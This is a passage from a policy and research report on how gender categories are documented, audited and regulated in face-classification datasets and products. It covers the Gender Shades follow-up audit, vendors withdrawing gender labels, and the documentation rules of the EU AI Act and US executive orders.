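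Automation may also remove the benefit to the writer, which is why Gebru and colleagues opposed it. Someone who approves a fluent draft in two minutes won't have thought much. Heger and colleagues point out the same conflict between automation and reflection. This concern is still untested, because Toma and colleagues measured the quality of the cards, not the effect on developers' thinking.

Practitioners may not lose much reflection if documentation is automated, because those whom Heger and colleagues interviewed filled in the form by hand and still didn't see its point. More than two thirds of the datasets on Hugging Face in 2023 had no documentation, and for someone downloading one of those, an automatically generated card would be better than none.

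Software could reasonably fill in the facts and leave people to write the reasons. Readers in the Data Cards studies wanted roughly this, and objected to automating answers that contained assumptions or rationales. Software could also ask the dataset's maker questions. If it found a column called "gender" with two values, it could ask why the dataset needs the column and what annotators should do with a person who fits neither value. A question about a column the maker created last week is harder to ignore than one of 57 questions on a general form.

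### An experiment on gender categories

None of these studies tests whether documentation changes the gender categories that people choose, but Boyd's method could be adapted to do so. An experimenter would recruit people who build datasets and give each a draft plan for collecting pictures of faces, in which three contractors mark every face "male" or "female". Participants would have an hour and a fixed budget to produce a final plan. Asking the people in the pictures their gender would cost more than paying contractors to judge it, so participants who chose to ask could collect fewer pictures. Without a trade-off like this, the experiment would measure only what participants are willing to say.

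The experimenter would assign participants to five groups at random.

| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Control | Spend the same time on a checklist about picture quality |
| Standard form | Answer the usual datasheet questions before finishing the plan |
| Gender questions | Answer the same form plus three questions: why the dataset needs gender, where the values came from and who fits none of them |
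| Late questions | Answer the same questions as the third group, after learning that the company has already paid for the labels |
| Automatic draft | Check and edit answers to those questions that a language model has written |

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether specific questions work better than a general form. Comparing the third group with each of the last two would measure the effects of timing and automation. The three extra questions would be mixed with others about age and lighting so participants couldn't easily guess what the study was about.

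Adding a category isn't always an improvement, so each participant should work on two plans, in random order. In one, the client wants to compare the pictures a search engine shows for each occupation with official employment statistics. Two categories are enough for this plan because the statistics count only women and men. In the other, the client wants to know whether a photo app works for all its users, which requires more than two categories. A useful form would lead people to change the second plan and leave the first mostly alone. If people added categories to both, the form would only have prompted them to do what they thought the experimenter wanted.

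The main result would be the final plan. Two judges following rules fixed in advance, without knowing which group a plan came from, would record whether it kept, changed or dropped the gender labels and who would assign those labels. A short interview at the end would establish who had noticed a problem. Anyone who noticed it but kept the plan unchanged would count as noticing without acting, a distinction that Boyd's study was too short to measure well.

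Suppose 10% of the control group changed the photo app plan, and the extra questions raised this to 30%. An experiment would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, or 310 across all five groups, more than 13 times as many as Boyd had. Keeping only the control group and the group with gender questions would reduce the total to 124, but the experiment could then not test the effects of timing or automation.

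A similar experiment could test readers by asking engineers to choose between two face datasets for the photo app, one with gender labels that annotators guessed and a smaller one in which people had stated their own gender. Half the engineers would see a full entry on how each dataset got its gender labels, and the other half would see only "Gender: male/female".

Participants in a laboratory study don't have a client who expects the usual two gender categories or a manager who sets a tight deadline. A company with 40 teams that build datasets could find out how much these pressures matter by giving the new questions to 20 teams, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' labelling instructions six months later. With so few teams, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, such as an increase from 10% to 50% in the share of teams that change their categories. It would take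 little extra work, because the teams would be writing the instructions anyway.

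## What published audits and rules have changed in products

Deadlines, clients and costs often keep a team from acting on a gender assumption it has noticed. Journalists and regulators can push the team to act by creating consequences for inaction. The best-documented example is what happened to the products tested in *Gender Shades* after the public learned how badly they classified darker-skinned women.

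### The follow-up to Gender Shades

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, 15 months after the original. They used the same politicians' portraits and counted errors the same way. They re-tested Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | Everyone, August 2018 |
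|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Microsoft's software went from misclassifying about 56 darker-skinned women to about 4. IBM's still got one in six wrong.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results, with names, seven weeks later. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once helped, since a company that did nothing would look worse as soon as a rival improved.

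IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, which is the best evidence that it caused the changes. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft had revised and expanded its training data, adding faces with a wider range of skin tones, ages and genders.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they might have improved just as much from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, so the two aren't a random sample. Kairos was taking the problem seriously and its product still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women, so a small company may have needed more time or money.

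Other explanations for the improvement are harder to rule out. Face software was improving generally in those years. The companies also knew what the test looked like. They never received the benchmark itself, but they could have downloaded similar portraits of members of parliament, so some of the improvement may be specific to pictures of that type. IBM also prepared its update while the results were still mostly private, so being told about the errors may have mattered as much as being named in a newspaper. The two effects are impossible to separate because the companies knew publication was coming.

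ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, objected that the follow-up ignored confidence levels. Software of this type usually gives a confidence score with each answer, and a careful customer would discard answers with low scores. Amazon raised the same point and added that a newer version of its product was available.

Confidence thresholds affect the figures. IBM ran its own version of the audit, counted only answers with at least 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women instead of 17%. For example, if the software classifies 100 women and gets 17 wrong, and the company discards 16 doubtful answers, 14 of them wrong, then 3 errors remain in 84 answers, or 3.6%. But 16 women get no answer, and a fair comparison would have to include how often that happens in each group. Confidence thresholds also can't explain the improvement, because both audits accepted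 whichever answer the software rated more likely.

IBM built Diversity in Faces, the dataset with gender scores between 0 and 1, to address the errors that *Gender Shades* had found. This created a new problem, because IBM took the pictures from Flickr, and the people who uploaded them could not have known that their pictures would end up in a face recognition dataset.

### A more accurate classifier with the same two answers

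After these updates, the products could still output only "male" or "female", so every answer about a non-binary person was still wrong. The gains in accuracy also didn't extend to everyone who fits one of those categories. In the 2019 Instagram audit, Microsoft's software still misclassified more than a quarter of the photos tagged #transman.

Engineers improved the figure that newspapers had printed, as one would expect from an audit that scored companies on two categories. An audit can make a company better at a task it already performs, but a company that doubts whether the task should be done at all has to stop doing it.

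### Google and Microsoft withdraw the feature

In February 2020 Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision, a service that developers use to label pictures. The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020) describes the email in which Google told developers that the service would now label everyone a "person". In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API to avoid bias*, Google said it made the change because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and cited its own principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

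If Google is right about that, collecting more faces won't help, so its diagnosis differs from the one IBM and Microsoft made in 2018. It was also easy to act on, because Google had never sold a separate gender classifier and gave up only two labels in a service that returns many others. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, who led the Instagram audit, welcomed the change but told VentureBeat he thought Google was trying to set itself apart from competitors.

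Dropping the two words also doesn't remove the bias that Schwemmer and colleagues found in Google's other labels. Some words reveal gender by themselves, and VentureBeat mentions a rival service that could return labels such as "waitress". To find such a bias, an auditor now has to supply the gender labels, because the product no longer does.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would end features that infer gender, age, emotion, smile, hair, facial hair and make-up from a face. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023.

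Most of the announcement's detailed reasoning is about emotion. The company found no agreed definition of emotion and no reliable link between emotion and facial expressions. Its reason for gender and the other attributes is that customers could misuse them to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, was more direct in a New York Times report reprinted as Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022). She said the gender classifier was binary, "and that's not consistent with our values."

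When Microsoft withdrew the classifier, its error rate on the *Gender Shades* portraits, the best-known test of it, was only 0.5%. Accuracy therefore can't have been the main reason, so the 2018 audit probably didn't lead directly to the withdrawal, though years of criticism from academics and activists may have.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested in the same report that companies may also have dropped some of these systems because they don't make much money. Microsoft couldn't say how many people used the features it was dropping. Narayanan predicted that companies would be slower to give up targeted advertising, which also relies on profiling people but is very profitable. Both explanations can be true, since companies can act on a principle much more easily when they lose little money by doing so.

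Microsoft kept the capability only for describing surroundings to blind and partially sighted people in apps such as Seeing AI. It has since eased its restrictions on some of the other attributes. In its current developer documentation, Microsoft lists emotion and gender as retired, but age, smile, facial hair, hair and make-up only as limited, and invites customers with a responsible use to contact it. Keeping make-up detection available is also consistent with a suggestion from critics of gender labels that customers interested in make-up should detect make-up rather than gender.

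IBM's gender classifier, by contrast, disappeared because the company left the face recognition market in June 2020, during the protests against racist policing in the United States.

### What Amazon and others still sell

Amazon has kept gender prediction in Rekognition, its face analysis service, despite bad publicity. Rekognition returns a "male" or "female" prediction with a confidence score, and the *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, list gender first among the examples of what it detects. The bad publicity included the 2018 test and an investigation by Jezebel, which found that Rekognition often misgendered trans people and misgendered every openly non-binary person in a set of photos.

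AWS has changed how it describes its software's gender predictions. *Gender*, an AWS page for programmers, describes the prediction as based on physical appearance and "not designed to categorize a person's gender identity". For example, the software might label a male actor in a wig and earrings as female. The page recommends the feature for statistics about groups, such as the percentage of women on a social media platform, and advises against using it for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services.

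AWS documents its gender category better than most face datasets do. It says that the category means perceived gender, acknowledges that there are only two values, and advises against some uses. But this advice, worded as "we don't recommend", is not a condition of sale, and a programmer can easily miss it. In *FaceDetail*, the main list of outputs, the entry for gender is one line with a link, whereas the entry for emotions includes a warning about misinterpretation.

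The recommended use also has a problem, because errors in group statistics cancel out only if the software mistakes women for men about as often as men for women. If the software classified 500 darker-skinned women and 500 darker-skinned men, got all the men right and misclassified women at the 2018 rate of 31.4%, it would report that 34% of the group are women. Amazon's current error rate may be much lower, but a customer would need to know it for each group before trusting the percentage. A social media platform could also ask its users their gender.

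Chinese companies sell similar features. Tencent Cloud's documentation for *DetectFace*, updated in May 2026, lists gender and "beauty" among the attributes. A sample response from Alibaba Cloud gives "Gender" the value "male". A customer who lost the feature at Microsoft could buy it elsewhere or train a classifier on one of many public datasets with gender labels. The withdrawals changed what two large companies sell, but probably had much less effect on how much gender classification takes place.

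### Whether anyone should sell gender classification

People who want to end automatic gender classification can grant that it is accurate for most people. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A camera records appearance, so software can at best reproduce a stranger's guess about someone's gender.
2. For some people the guess is wrong, and for non-binary people a two-value system is always wrong.
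3. A company that sells the guess as a general-purpose feature can't see what its customers do with it, and some will use it to decide how to treat individuals.
4. Customers with a legitimate need can usually meet it in another way, by asking people or by detecting something more relevant.
5. So companies should stop selling it.

The third premise matters most. At the average rates in the Instagram audit, a changing-room door that opened only for faces classified as female would refuse 17 of every 1,000 women who tagged themselves #woman and 127 of every 1,000 who tagged themselves #transwoman. A seller of the classifier who prohibited this use would have no easy way to detect it, because the door would send the same kind of picture as a researcher.

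The case for keeping gender classification is clearest in large data audits, such as the one by Girrbach and colleagues, because researchers can't ask everyone pictured for their gender and often want to measure perceived gender anyway.

Search is a harder case because gender labels would help a picture editor find photographs of women engineers faster. Captions and biographies are better sources where they exist, since they usually reflect how the person wants to be described. The labels help most with uncaptioned pictures of strangers, where nobody can correct a mistake.

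Blind people have a stronger claim. A sighted person who walks into a room forms an impression of everyone's gender without asking permission, and it seems unfair to refuse a blind person the same fallible impression. Software could express the uncertainty by saying someone "looks like a woman", and could also describe hair and clothes.

None of these uses requires a general-purpose product that returns "male" or "female" for any face a customer uploads. Researchers can run their own classifier on a fixed set of pictures, check a sample by hand and publish only totals. An app for blind users can keep the output on one person's phone. So the argument for ending the general product is strong, but it doesn't justify banning the technique, because a ban would remove a way to find discrimination. Microsoft's policy is close to this position, although the company made an exception only for accessibility,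 not research.

### What the EU requires, and when

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must document the data behind "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 10 covers the data's origin, its labelling, the search for biases, and assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For a gender column, companies must therefore write down whether it records sex, self-identified gender or perceived gender, which the standard datasheet doesn't require. The annex on technical documentation calls for "datasheets" with details of provenance, selection and labelling.

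These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law passed in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The preamble to the Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as reasons for the delay. The missing standards will influence how detailed a statement of assumptions has to be.

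The Act treats gender classification more leniently than some other ways of sorting people. It bans the use of biometric data to deduce a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, but not their gender. Software that infers gender from faces probably counts as high-risk, since that category covers biometric categorisation by protected characteristics, including sex. If so, Amazon could keep offering the feature in Europe after December 2027, provided it meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

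The Omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. Article 4a of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act now lets companies process especially sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had such permission. Gender is not a sensitive category in EU law, so a company can record that someone is a woman without meeting these conditions. However, a record of someone's hormone treatment is health data, so testing how a medical system works for transgender patients may well require this permission.

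One especially useful condition requires the company to record why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do. Practitioners in the Data Cards studies found this question about reasons the hardest to answer, and here they can't leave it blank. Other conditions bar anyone else from accessing the data and require the company to delete it once it has corrected the bias, so an independent auditor could not easily repeat the test. The article also doesn't require companies to look for bias in the first place.

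A separate rule applies to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, companies releasing a new model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data on an official template. The summary lists large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most data, and describes how the company handled copyright and illegal content. A reader could learn from it that a model was trained on a particular forum, but not what any gender label in the data meant.

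### Reflection or form-filling

No one yet knows how compulsory documentation will affect gender categories in high-risk systems, because the duty hasn't started, but voluntary model cards give reason for caution. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a card, but only 183 cards contained any of the search terms for harmful bias or uniform output. Safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test.

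Chae and colleagues also found that a model's popularity had almost no relation to how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance. The company that made the model mattered much more. If documentation follows company habits rather than user demand, a legal requirement could improve the worst cards, but it could just as easily lead companies to put the same approved paragraph in every card.

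Miceli and colleagues list regulation as one of four motives that might lead companies to document reflexively, alongside preserving knowledge, accountability between organisations and making audits possible. The last two depend on a reader who can ask questions. Under the AI Act, companies assess their own compliance for most stand-alone high-risk systems and keep the file for the authorities, who may read it only after something has gone wrong. A team may therefore expect nobody to read its statement of assumptions, and so have little reason to think hard about it.

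Regulators could easily check whether companies think about what they write about a gender column or copy it from a template. In 2028, they could request the files for 100 hiring systems and compare the reasons each company gave. If the reasons differ with the purpose of the system, somebody has probably thought about them, but if 80 files contain the same two sentences, companies are copying a template.

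### Rules that contain gender assumptions

Laws can contain assumptions about gender, as the Omnibus does. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The preamble lists "exposed female breasts" among intimate parts. A company that wants its filter to follow this wording exactly has to decide whether a bare chest is female, which means classifying gender from a body. The preamble doesn't define "female" or explain how to treat a picture of a trans man or a non-binary person. The ban protects people, mostly women, from serious abuse, and a company can avoid classifying gender by blocking all bare chests.

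In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Defining Women from Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth to the Federal Government*, whose purpose is to make US federal agencies treat sex as binary and fixed. It defines sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female" and instructs agencies to offer only those two options on forms that require a person's sex, and not to ask about gender identity. Britain's Sullivan Review also favoured collecting sex at birth, but would allow a separate question on gender identity. The order does not regulate AI companies, but it will affect them through their data. If a dataset is built from federal forms that follow the order, it will record only male or female, and developers will not be able to use it to test how a system works for transgender people.

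A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025 and covers the language models that agencies buy. Vendors must not deliberately build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology, and includes "transgenderism", which it doesn't define, among the concepts it objects to.

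Supporters of the order can argue that it applies only to government purchases and that taxpayers shouldn't fund a chatbot that presents one side of a dispute as fact. But a model can't be neutral on every question about gender. If a user asks it to write about a trans woman, it has to choose a pronoun, and some people will see either choice as ideological. An agency that objects only to "she" would be enforcing a normative assumption, just as a company does when it hides one in a label.

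Vendors can comply with the order by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), its specifications or its test results. The White House budget office's guidance of December 2025 lists model, system or data cards among the documents that agencies should obtain. Researchers designed these cards partly to reveal unequal treatment of women and minorities, but the cards now also serve as evidence that a model doesn't favour diversity policies. A vendor could meet both aims by honestly explaining how its model handles gender and why, but one that fears losing a contract may write as little as possible.
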